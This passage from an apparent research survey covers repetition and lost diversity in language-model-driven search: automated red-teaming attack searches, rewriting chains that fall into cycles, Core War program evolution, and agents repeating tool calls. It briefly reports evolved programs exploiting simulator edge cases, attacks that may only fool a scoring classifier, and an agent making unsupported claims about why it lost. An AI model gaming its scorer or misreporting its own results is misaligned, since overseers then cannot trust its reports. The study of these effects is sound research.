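Robotics and other fields with noisy measurements have remedies for both problems. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) compares several, including testing each solution repeatedly, keeping many solutions per cell, and moving an elite to another cell when further tests show it was mislabeled. RainbowPlus keeps many prompts per cell, so a prompt with one lucky score can't replace a good attack. But it never retests or removes a prompt, so its false successes accumulate.

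## Repeated rewriting without selection: do language models circle back on their own?

Every search described so far gave successful attempts some advantage, so it is hard to tell how much of the repetition comes from that advantage and how much from the model writing the attempts. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) removed the advantage by having a language model rewrite a small program 300 times in a row and accepting every valid change, good or bad. Most runs still kept returning to the same few structures, so repetition can occur without a reward. Its severity depends heavily on the instruction and the model.

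### Programs and their skeletons

The programs steer an agent around a grid. IF chooses between two branches, WHILE repeats a step, and PROGN runs two steps in order. The agent can check whether the cell ahead, to the left or to the right is empty or holds a wall, a hazard or a resource, and it can combine checks with AND, OR and NOT. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing.

At each step, the model receives the rules of the language, the current program and a one-line instruction such as "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." If the reply breaks the rules, the model tries again. A valid reply becomes the next current program. The prompt never includes earlier versions, so the model can't detect when it repeats one.

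Gurkan and colleagues recorded each program twice, once in full and once as a skeleton. The skeleton keeps the control operators and the way the parts nest, but replaces every check, direction and action with the name of its category. In this made-up run, the wording changes at every step and the structure never does:

| Step | Full program | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD) | IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION) |
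| 1 | IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD) | the same |
| 2 | IF(IS_HAZARD(FORWARD), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD) | the same |
| 3 | IF(IS_HAZARD(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD) | the same |
| 4 | IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD) | the same |

The run visited four distinct programs, all with the same skeleton, and returned to the first at step 4. It could have visited many more without changing the skeleton. With four checks, three directions and four choices for each of the two actions, 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 programs share it.

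### Fifty ways of asking for a change

The first experiment tested 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs of different sizes, for a total of 150 runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. In 71 percent of the runs, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. In 87 percent, it produced fewer than 20 distinct skeletons. At least 281 of the 300 rewrites in each of those runs, or over 93 percent, therefore had a structure that had already appeared. (A rewrite that keeps the structure of the program just before it counts as a return too.)

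For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran a classical form of mutation that picks a random point in the program and replaces everything below it with random code. These runs averaged about 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons, so the programming language allows plenty of variety. The comparison isn't quite even, because random replacement can change half a program in one step, while many of the 50 instructions are for a "slight", "small" or "minor" change, which a model can make by swapping LEFT for RIGHT.

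The full results suggest that the wording of the instruction matters. Only 20 of the 150 runs reached 20 skeletons, and 15 of those came from just five instructions, which reached 20 from every starting program. Four of the five are the only instructions that ask for creative or exploratory changes, and the fifth asks for "structural changes". Gurkan and colleagues describe the effect of wording as hard to predict, and some cases are puzzling, such as an instruction to change "the existing structure" that never got beyond seven skeletons, but asking for exploration had a consistent effect.

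Following instructions can't explain all of the repetition, though. About two billion programs share the skeleton of the medium-sized starting program, so a model could make small changes for 300 steps without repeating itself. When told to make "small adjustments" to that program, the model produced only ten distinct programs. The same instruction produced 241 from the large program, but these had only seven distinct skeletons. Of the 50 runs from the large program, 35 reached 100 distinct programs, compared with four and five from the other two starting programs. A longer program has more words to swap, so a run can produce many distinct programs even when their structure barely changes.

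### Chance and choice of model

The second experiment repeated four of the instructions 30 times each, always from the medium-sized program.

| The instruction asks for | Mean distinct programs | Mean distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model explored about as widely as random mutation. With the other three, it found most of its programs in the first 50 to 100 steps and then mostly revisited them. The averages are too far apart for chance to explain, but a single run can still be misleading. In the first experiment, for example, the exploratory instruction produced only 162 programs from the same starting point.

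That calls for caution about the third experiment, which ran each of seven models once with each of the four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, with as few as six distinct programs and a single skeleton. In its best run, GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced 301 distinct programs, counting the starting one, so every rewrite was new. It also reached 225 skeletons, well above the average for random mutation. Gurkan and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning, and both produced more variety with it. The researchers don't know whether the extra computation is responsible, and they note that repeated corrections of invalid programs may have added some variety for certain models. But the result shows that language models don't inevitably converge.

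### Why two programs can trap a run

A run that keeps returning to a small set of states has reached an attractor. The attractor may be a fixed point, which the model reproduces unchanged, or a cycle. Gurkan and colleagues drew each run as a network, with an arrow from every program to the one that followed it. Cycles of two programs were common, and in one run the model spent most of its 300 steps alternating between the same two. Among skeletons, most cycles had length one, meaning that the structure stayed the same from one step to the next.

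The design of the experiment makes such traps likely. Each rewrite depends only on the current program, so if the most probable change to A gives B and the most probable change to B gives A, nothing in the prompt discourages the model from going back and forth. If each change has a probability of 98 percent, the run will take 1/0.02 = 50 rewrites on average to escape, and it may soon get stuck in another pair. The recorded runs often look like this, with dozens of steps in one small region, a sudden jump and another long stay. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the model was sampling at a temperature of 1.0.

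Attack searches that rewrite earlier prompts can also fall into cycles. Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter compares a new prompt only with its parent, so it can't detect a search that alternates between two prompts if they differ enough to pass. Hong and colleagues' novelty reward, which compares each new prompt with the history of earlier ones, would discourage such a cycle.

### The same pattern in text, images and ordinary code

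Two-step cycles had already turned up in paraphrasing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. They measured how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier:

$$\tau=1-\frac{d(T_1,T_3)+d(T_2,T_4)+\dots+d(T_{M-2},T_M)}{M-2}$$

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the share of the text that must be edited to turn one version into the other. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. Neighbouring versions differed more than versions two rounds apart, so the models were alternating rather than leaving the text unchanged, which would also give a high τ.

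Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to tasks whose steps can be reversed. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Small edits to a program can be reversed in the same way. When the researchers showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and required something different from both, it still settled into cycles, but longer ones of three versions.

Their experiment did include a kind of selection, since the model wrote ten candidates at each round and the most probable one went forward. Choosing among the ten at random weakened the cycle, so some of the repetition came from favoring likely text. Gurkan and colleagues' runs did not have this preference.

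Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, and repeated this loop 100 times. They started from 100 varied descriptions at each of seven temperatures. The 700 runs drifted far from where they began and ended in stock scenes such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and grand interiors. Gurkan and colleagues cite the paper's figure of 12 dominant motifs, but that figure comes from an algorithm that divides the final descriptions into clusters, and the same procedure gave 14 to 20 clusters when Hintze and colleagues analysed each temperature separately. The images are good evidence that the endpoints were generic, but the exact number of motifs is uncertain.

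These loops also show objective drift, since the task was to describe a picture and draw it again, and the subject of the picture was soon lost. Transmission chains make it possible to measure this kind of forgetting. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts through chains of 50 rewrites and fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

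$$\text{final}=I+s\cdot\text{initial}$$

If |s| is below 1, repeating the chain moves a text's value towards I/(1 − s), and the strength of the pull is 1 − s. For example, if I were 8 and s were 0.2 for reading difficulty, a text that started at 20 would end the chain at 12 and one that started at 5 would end at 9, both closer to the limit of 10. The pull was stronger when the instruction was to continue a text than when it was to rephrase it. This can be consistent with the programs, where freer instructions led to more variety, because the line measures how much of the starting text's character is lost, and a model can lose that character and still write something new each time.

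Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, also found that the instruction had a strong effect. The output of the same eight-billion-parameter model settled when the model was told to make a sentence more fluent, but drifted when it was told to summarise and negate the sentence. The evidence is thin because the test used only one starting sentence and 50 steps, and the fluency instruction also told the model to preserve the meaning exactly.

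For ordinary programming languages, the evidence is more mixed. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to improve the readability of 230 pieces of Java code five times in succession. On code whose names had all been replaced with meaningless ones, the model left 31 percent of lines unchanged in the first round and 90 percent in the fifth. This settling is desirable, because readable code should need fewer improvements. But when the model was told to focus on meaningful names, it kept renaming things in later rounds, sometimes back and forth. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) found a more harmful kind of alternation. When models repeatedly fixed bugs in the same code, some runs switched endlessly between a correct version and an incorrect one.

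### Mixing models

If each model has its own attractors, using several models might keep a search moving. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game where programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Unlike the setup Gurkan and colleagues used, this search has an objective and opponents. It also uses a MAP-Elites archive, which already protects variety.

Four copies of the search ran side by side, each with its own archive. In the mixed version, each copy used a different model to write and rewrite programs: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. After every round, each copy sent its best program to the others, which added it to their opponents and, if its category was still empty, to their archives. Donaghy and Rastogi compared this with four copies that all used the same model and with a single search that made as many model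 calls as the four copies combined. They then merged the four archives, keeping the best program in each category.

| | Cells filled | Sum of fitness over filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four copies, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

The same-model copies filled slightly fewer cells than the single search, so splitting the work and merging the archives doesn't explain the wider coverage. Exchanged programs were also more likely to fall into a cell that the receiving archive had not filled when they came from a different model (42 to 48 percent) than when all copies used the same model (9 to 35 percent).

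The evidence on quality is weaker. Fitness depends on the opponents, which differed between the three versions, and Donaghy and Rastogi don't mention rescoring the archives against a common set. Their graph's caption also gives the same-model version the highest final total, which contradicts the table. On a held-out test against human-written programs, the mixed version had the best average for all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, its lead over the same-model version was small (85.0 versus 82.5 percent), and there were few runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained much more, rising from 53.8 to 70.0 percent. But Haiku's archive could receive programs from stronger models, so its gain may come from the quality of those programs rather than from variety.

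When Wang and colleagues alternated among four models for paraphrasing, the two-step cycle persisted. This is compatible with the DEI result, because a single text passed through all four models, and each could return it to much the same wording. In DEI, each model builds its own archive, and a program from another model can't displace what is already there. More frequent exchange might remove this benefit. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), frequent migration between two populations of programs merged them into one.

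Mixing models can also add less variety than their number suggests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 71 to 82 percent between different models' answers to the same open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study had no human answers for comparison, and that two answers to the same question will always resemble each other more than answers to different questions. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) uses repeated runs of one model as a baseline. In interpreting clinical cases, 16 models produced as much variety as 1.69 independent contributors, compared with 1.43 for the single model. The models had to choose from a fixed list of frameworks, which may have made their answers more alike.

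### What a run without a goal leaves open

Gurkan and colleagues used a tiny programming language and mostly small models. Real programming languages appear far more often in training data, so a model may handle them differently. Gurkan and colleagues also compared only the text of programs, not their behaviour. Two programs with the same structure can do opposite things, such as turning away from a hazard or driving into it, so a search could find useful differences without changing that structure.

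The model also had no objective, no opponent and no record of its earlier attempts. An attacker usually has all three, and they could either break a cycle or reinforce it. A defender that blocks a familiar attack could force the attacker out of a cycle, and Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection might do the same. But if the attacks in the cycle succeed, selection would favour them and make the cycle harder to leave. Their experiment can't show which effect is stronger, and neither can DEI, since all its versions used selection. Rerunning the 300-step chains with and without a score, and with one model or several, would separate the effects.

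## Digital Red Queen: an arms race between programs in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for the game Core War. Unlike the 300-step rewriting chains, this process had a score and opponents, and each new program had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. Over time, the winners became better at beating programs they had not faced before, and winners from separate runs performed more alike. This convergence may mean that separate searches were discovering the same good way to play, although such a loss of variety would usually be a bad sign in a search for attacks.

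### How Core War works

Core War is a 1984 game in which two or more programs, called warriors, fight in a shared block of computer memory, called the core. Kumar and colleagues used a core of 8,000 cells arranged in a ring, with one instruction per cell. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, and the last warrior running wins.

The core does not separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. The instruction DAT stops any process that tries to run it. Some warriors scatter DATs across the core, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent before striking. A warrior can also start extra processes, called threads, and its opponent must then stop all of them.

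The score of warrior i in a battle is

$$f_i=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

where N is the number of warriors, T the number of steps (at most 80,000), and A is 1 while a warrior is alive and 0 afterwards. At every step, the survivors share the reward equally. Suppose one of two warriors destroys the other after 20,000 steps. Each has earned 0.25 by then, and the survivor earns another 1.5 over the remaining 60,000 steps, so it wins by 1.75 to 0.25. If both survive to the end, each gets 1.

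### One new champion per round

Digital Red Queen (DRQ) starts with a single warrior, w₀. In round 1 it evolves a warrior to beat w₀, in round 2 a warrior to beat both of these, and so on:

$$w_t=\arg\max_w\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(w;\{w_0,\dots,w_{t-1}\})\bigr]$$

The champions of earlier rounds never change. The opponents differ from round to round, but the task is always to win at Core War, so the objective does not drift.

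Within each round, the search uses MAP-Elites and sorts warriors into cells by how many threads they start and how much of the core they touch. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, either writes a new warrior or modifies one from the archive. The model receives a short manual for the programming language but no results from the battles. Larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests.

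The new warrior fights all its opponents in one battle, so it can also gain when they destroy each other. A high score in a round therefore doesn't prove it would beat each opponent individually. Kumar and colleagues used one-on-one battles for their later tests.

### Why old opponents discourage cycling

Training only against the latest champion assumes that a program that beats it also beats the champions before it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a series of improvements can lead back to the start.

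Suppose a search can choose rock, paper, scissors or a generalist. Among the first three, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The generalist beats each of them but scores only 0.4. If the search scores choices against only the latest champion, it never picks the generalist, because one of the other three always scores 1. It moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The table instead shows each choice's average score against all earlier champions.

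| Earlier champions | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | **1** | −1 | 0.4 |
| Rock, paper | −0.5 | **0.5** | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rock, paper, paper | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | **0.4** |
| Rock, paper, paper, generalist | −0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.3** |

The generalist wins in the third round and remains the best choice afterwards. Without it, the search would still rotate through the other three, but more slowly.

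Kumar and colleagues counted cycles, meaning sets of three champions in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. They found 77 percent fewer cycles when each new warrior faced the last ten champions than when it faced only the last one.

Ten may be far too few to rule out cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied games whose strategies fall into layers of skill, with cycles only inside a layer. They proved that a search with a limited memory of opponents converges if each new strategy beats everything in memory and the memory is at least as large as the lowest layer represented in it. But layers can be enormous. Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

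### An objective that changes less and less

A growing history also slows the search down. To keep the arithmetic simple, let F_t(w) be warrior w's average score in separate battles against t opponents. When champion w_t joins them, the average changes by

$$F_{t+1}(w)-F_t(w)=\frac{f(w;w_t)-F_t(w)}{t+1}$$

The second opponent accounts for half of the new average, but the twentieth for only a twentieth. A warrior that did well in one round will probably do well in the next, so some slowing of change within a run is built in. With a history of fixed length K, the newest champion always counts for 1/K once the history is full, and the objective stops settling. (The longest history in the experiments was ten champions, and the runs seem to have lasted 20 rounds, so even that version eventually dropped its oldest opponents.)

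This stability has a drawback. Miconi and Channon warn in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that selection against a growing hall of fame "ossifies" and becomes tailored to the history of one run. They cite experiments by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors but did worse against robots evolved without one.

Samvelyan also notes that a player can waste many games on opponents it already beats easily. One remedy is to choose opponents based on the player's win rate x against them. For example, weights proportional to x(1 − x) favour evenly matched opponents. Old opponents don't always help in practice. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), card-game players that trained against the current version of themselves scored 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points higher than those that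 trained against saved versions.

Beating one's own ancestors is therefore weak evidence of ability. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical) and all possible opponents (global). Researchers can estimate global progress by testing against opponents from outside the run. The paper compares four methods for evolving predator and prey robots. All four eventually made global progress, but the best kept no archive of old opponents. It used some current opponents for training and others to reject changes that helped only locally.

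### From specialists to generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran DRQ for a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 search steps per run. Of the human warriors, 283 (96.3 percent) lost to or drew with at least one of the resulting warriors, and 89.1 percent lost to at least one. Most of this success came from evolution, since warriors the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7 percent of the human warriors on average, and sets of eight attempts collectively beat 22.1 percent.

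A typical evolved warrior, however, beat or drew with only 27.9 percent of the human warriors. The collective figure counts a human warrior if any of the 294 evolved ones could match it, and one of those had trained against that opponent. Even without this advantage, if each evolved warrior had an independent 27.9 percent chance, the probability that all of them would fail against a given opponent would be about 1 in 10⁴², so the 11 human warriors that none of them matched must have been hard for all of them.

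For the multi-round experiment, Kumar and colleagues started a run from each of 96 varied human warriors. They then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human warriors. Each run trains against only one human warrior, its starting opponent, so nearly all of the 317 were new to it. This is a much better test of global progress than battles against ancestors.

Generality, the share of the 317 programs that a champion beat or drew with, rose on average over the rounds. One champion that the paper prints as an example of strong play beat 80.1 percent and drew with another 4.4 percent. That is fairly close to the collective result of the 294 specialists, although the two test sets differ.

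Generality rose for every history length, even when a new warrior faced only the previous champion. Each round's archive started with all the earlier champions, whatever the history length, so the search could still build on old solutions when new warriors no longer fought them. This may explain the difference from the rock-paper-scissors example.

### Diversity within a run, across rounds and across runs

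DRQ can keep one kind of diversity while losing another. Kumar and colleagues represent a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the 317 human warriors, and its source code by a text embedding.

| What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|
| Warriors in the archive of one round | The archive keeps warriors with different thread counts and memory use |
| Behaviour of successive champions in a run | It changed less from round to round |
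| Behaviour of champions from 96 separate runs | Its variance fell slowly |
| Source code of champions from 96 separate runs | Its variance stayed about the same |

The fall in variance across runs is surprising because the runs had different starting warriors and never exchanged programs. The effect is also weak enough that Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs, and some individual runs didn't show it. They fitted a curve in which variance falls by the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles. If each doubling removed a tenth of the initial variance, for example, removing all of it would take ten doublings, or 1,024 rounds.

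The source code did not converge in the same way. In *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, Sakana AI compares this with birds and bats, which evolved wings separately. The company was behind part of the work.

The code may have kept changing while the variance stayed constant, since all the runs could move in a common direction and remain equally far apart. The embeddings appear to contain some relevant information, because a linear model using them explained a little under half of the variation in generality among held-out warriors (R² = 0.461). Still, text embeddings may miss structural similarities between programs that use different labels or numbers.

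*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) found that source code can even become more varied during a competition. Language model agents repeatedly edited a program between matches. In ten tournaments of BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, one model faced the same opponent each time, and its ten programs generally grew less alike over 15 rounds. Some of this divergence is to be expected because agents start from supplied code. The comparison also covers only the programs' text, so they might still have behaved alike.

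### Loss of exploration or discovery of a good strategy

Convergence could mean that the search stopped exploring too early and every run produced similar, mediocre warriors, or that one kind of warrior does well against many opponents and most runs were moving towards it. Rising generality favours the second explanation, because a search that was repeating itself would not be expected to improve against unfamiliar human-written warriors.

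Kumar and colleagues averaged the scores in 1,920 archives and found that the best warriors ran many threads and touched little memory. Running many threads makes sense because an opponent has to stop every one. Among warriors with few threads, those that spread widely through the core did best. These averages are only a rough guide to good strategy, since each score depends on the opponents in that round.

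Czarnecki and colleagues give a more general reason to expect convergence. In the nine games they examined, mid-level players could succeed with many styles that beat one another in cycles, while the strongest strategies were much less varied. If Core War has the same structure, any search that keeps finding stronger programs will lose variety.

Warriors that beat a large share of the test set will have somewhat similar results even if they fight differently. Two warriors that each beat 80 percent of it must share victories over at least 60 percent of it, whereas two that each beat half might share none. Rising generality and falling variance are therefore not independent findings. One could separate them by comparing equally general champions from early and late rounds and checking whether the late ones are still more alike than the early ones.

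The runs also used the same language model, instructions and archive categories. GPT-4.1 mini's own tendencies could therefore explain part of the convergence in behaviour. The source code did not converge, which is some evidence against this explanation, but only repeating the experiment with other models would settle the question.

Donaghy and Rastogi used DRQ's code to run a search that mixed four models. Against held-out human-written warriors, each model did better in the mixed search than when searching alone, by 1.7 to 11.7 percentage points. These gains suggest that a single-model search misses useful strategies, since one that had already found the best strategy would have gained nothing from the other models. The smaller gains could be due to chance.

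Both explanations can be partly true. DRQ's convergence was useful because it found strategies that work against many opponents, but it probably also stopped short of better ones. Convergence has another drawback for testers, since a generalist can win without revealing each opponent's flaws. If champions from different runs lose to the same human warriors, running the search again would not uncover what the first run missed.

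An arms race need not produce convergence. *PopuLoRA* (2026) describes populations of teacher models that set problems and student models that solve them. The lead kept switching between teachers and students, and members of each population became more specialised. Both sides kept learning in PopuLoRA, whereas DRQ's old champions stay fixed, so a warrior that can handle all of them keeps its advantage.

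### Removing the archive

Kumar and colleagues tested whether diversity within a round matters by putting all warriors in a single cell, so that the search kept only the highest-scoring warrior found so far. Fitness was lower in every round, especially the later ones.

Small changes to a Core War program often break it, so MAP-Elites probably helps by keeping weak warriors that later changes can turn into strong ones. The gap between the full archive and the single-cell version grows in later rounds, perhaps partly because the full archive can start with several earlier champions and the single cell with only one.

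The test therefore removed both the behavioural categories and the ability to store more than one warrior. A version that stored as many warriors without sorting them by behaviour would show how much the categories contribute. The comparison also measured fitness within each round, so it doesn't show whether the archive affects generality or convergence across runs.

Designers don't have to choose the categories themselves. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a forerunner of DRQ, uses a language model to compare each program with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decide whether it differs enough to count as new. A program that doesn't replaces its nearest neighbour only if it performs better. This version did better overall than versions that pursued only performance or only novelty. However, the model's assessment of novelty can be wrong even when the game's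 score is right.

### What an exact winner removes

The Core War simulator scores warriors by tracking which ones are still running, so a warrior can't win by only appearing to have won. This makes the convergence easier to interpret, since DRQ's champions actually beat more human warriors. When a classifier does the scoring, an attack can win by only appearing to succeed. If 96 attackers converged under a classifier, they might all have found the same flaw in it, a possibility that Tava could not exclude.

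Chance still affects the scores, because the result of a battle depends on where the warriors start. Kumar and colleagues averaged scores over 20 battles with random starting positions. For two evenly matched warriors whose battles always end in an early knockout, the average score of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.22. A search that tries hundreds of candidates will therefore favour some lucky ones. Running more battles would identify the lucky warriors, whereas a biased classifier may only repeat its mistake when it is rerun.

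Matched tests can reduce this noise further. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, let language model agents revise their strategies for auctions and for a market in which firms choose how much to produce. They tested each revision and the existing strategy against the same saved opponents under the same random conditions, and accepted the revision only if it earned sufficiently more. In the market game, their agents ended slightly closer to the theoretical equilibrium (a distance of 0.065) than agents without this test (0.077).

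Proxy gaming is possible even though the simulator determines the winner exactly, because the simulator is itself a program. Some warriors written by the language model exploited edge cases in it, for example by making numbers grow exponentially to enormous sizes, and Kumar and colleagues had to add code to handle such cases. The score can also differ from what a designer wants, as when a warrior in a crowded battle benefits from fights between others.

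Few tasks have a simulator like Core War's. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent, because an agent stops improving once it has learned everything a fixed test can measure. DRQ makes its test harder by adding opponents but keeps the same rule for winning. If the evaluator changes too, a higher score may reflect a better agent or a different standard, and researchers need an outside test to tell which.

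A match result also doesn't explain why a program won. This hardly matters in DRQ, because the language model never sees the results and selection decides which programs to keep. But Yang and colleagues' agents had records of their matches and had to work out what to change. In more than 17 percent of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost. o3 made edits that had no basis in earlier results or tests in almost 80 percent of rounds.

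## Repeated actions and limited context in long tasks

In Gurkan and colleagues' rewriting chains, the model never saw its earlier programs, so it could not tell when it was repeating one. Agents on long tasks usually have some record of what they have tried, and they often repeat themselves anyway. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest two main reasons. Shortening the record removes failed attempts, and agents learn too little from the failures they can still see. These experiments use puzzles, simulated apps and household tasks, all without an opponent.

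### Four ways to carry a history

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program that runs an agent has to supply the history again at every step. The simplest option is to supply the full transcript of actions and results, but this takes more computation at each step, and the transcript eventually outgrows the context window. Truncation deletes the oldest entries, while summarisation replaces them with a shorter text, which the same model often writes. An agent can also keep notes in a file that it updates and rereads. Many systems combine these methods, for example by keeping the last few messages word for word and summarising the earlier ones.

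A long run needs many summaries, and each one condenses the previous summary together with whatever has happened since. If one summary omits a detail, the later ones can't restore it.

Suppose the agent that looks for errors in a calculator submits 7 × 8 at step 12, and the calculator correctly displays 56. At step 30, a summary records that the agent has tested small multiplications and found no errors. At step 31, nothing in the agent's context shows that it has already tried 7 × 8, so it may submit it again. The next summary will probably be much like the last, and the agent can then repeat the same test.

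With the full transcript, the agent could see that 7 × 8 had already failed to expose an error. But the transcript would also show it thirty small sums in a row, and language models tend to continue patterns, so the likeliest next action might be another small sum. (An agent that inherits another agent's transcript may even inherit its drift.)

Some endless repetition happens simply because the agent's code has no effective limit on repeated calls. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 68 confirmed cases of this flaw in 47 projects.

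### What a summary changes

Losing facts should matter little if the agent can look them up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent can query without limit. With context limits of about 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation worked as well as summaries or slightly better, even though it deleted most of the history. Summaries were clearly better only at the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where agents completed 72.8 percent of tasks with summaries and 42.2 percent with truncation.

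One explanation is that summaries lose detail from the most recent steps, while truncation keeps those steps intact. The researchers measured how far the agent's probabilities for its next action under different histories were from those under the full transcript, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.149 when the agent had an old summary followed by the new steps word for word. It rose to 0.233 when a new summary absorbed those steps, and to 0.289 when they were left out. Summarising the recent steps therefore raised the distance 60 percent as much as leaving them out did.

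Min and colleagues also restarted agents from the same point with and without a new summary. The first action after the summary was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, and the agents repeated more of their earlier actions.

In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the damage builds up gradually or comes from a few bad summaries. For each of 197 summaries, they ran the agent to the end nine times with the summary and nine times without it. Runs with the summary were longer on average in 151 cases, when chance alone would give about half. Most of the increases were small, and only 11 summaries lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

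Rare bad summaries matter more in longer runs. If they occurred independently at this rate, a run with 20 summaries would have a 68 percent chance of including at least one.

### Counting exact repeats

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied the clearest form of repetition, in which an agent makes the same tool call as before and gets the same result. They call this a loop, but an adversarial loop need not repeat anything, so "exact repeat" is less confusing. If aₜ is the call at step t, oₜ its result and κ a function that removes differences in formatting, the detector compares

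$$x_t=(\kappa(a_t),\,o_t)$$

with the same pair at every earlier step. Step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t. A repeated call with a new result doesn't count, because checking something again can be sensible.

In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited.

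This task comes from CodeGym, a collection of programming problems turned into puzzles that an agent solves with tools. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 300 such tasks, with up to 30 rounds each, and shortened the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. They designed several of their summaries to record past actions.

| What the agent could read | Runs with an exact repeat | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
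| Full transcript | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary with a trace of executed calls | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary with warnings about past actions | 54.0% | 24.0% |
| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% | 23.3% |
| Truncated history | 65.3% | 18.0% |

The special summaries hardly helped. Each of those results comes from a single run through the tasks, so differences of about five points could be chance. Standard summaries also made three Gemini models repeat themselves more, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate on the same tasks rose from 33.1 to 61.9 percent. But Llama-3.1-8B repeated itself in about 44 percent of runs with or without summaries.

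Runs with repeats failed more often than runs without them (85 versus 68 percent for Qwen3-8B). A hard task could cause both repeats and failure, so this difference doesn't prove that repeats cause failure. When Chen and colleagues had a program refuse repeated calls and return the earlier result, the agent kept proposing them and solved almost the same number of tasks as before. Repeats may therefore be mostly a symptom of being stuck, although each refused call still used up one of the agent's rounds.

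### Training on the agent's own alternatives

DeLoop changes the agent rather than its history. It pairs a repeated action from a recorded run, labeled as rejected, with the first later action that is neither the same call nor a repeat, labeled as preferred. In the server example, the rejected action is the repeated search and the preferred action is marking the server as visited. The method needs no correct answers, and 82.6 percent of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed their task.

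The agent then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. For a history x, preferred action y⁺ and rejected action y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here π is the agent, π_ref is its untrained copy, β is a constant, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one.

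| Model, with summaries | Runs with an exact repeat | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
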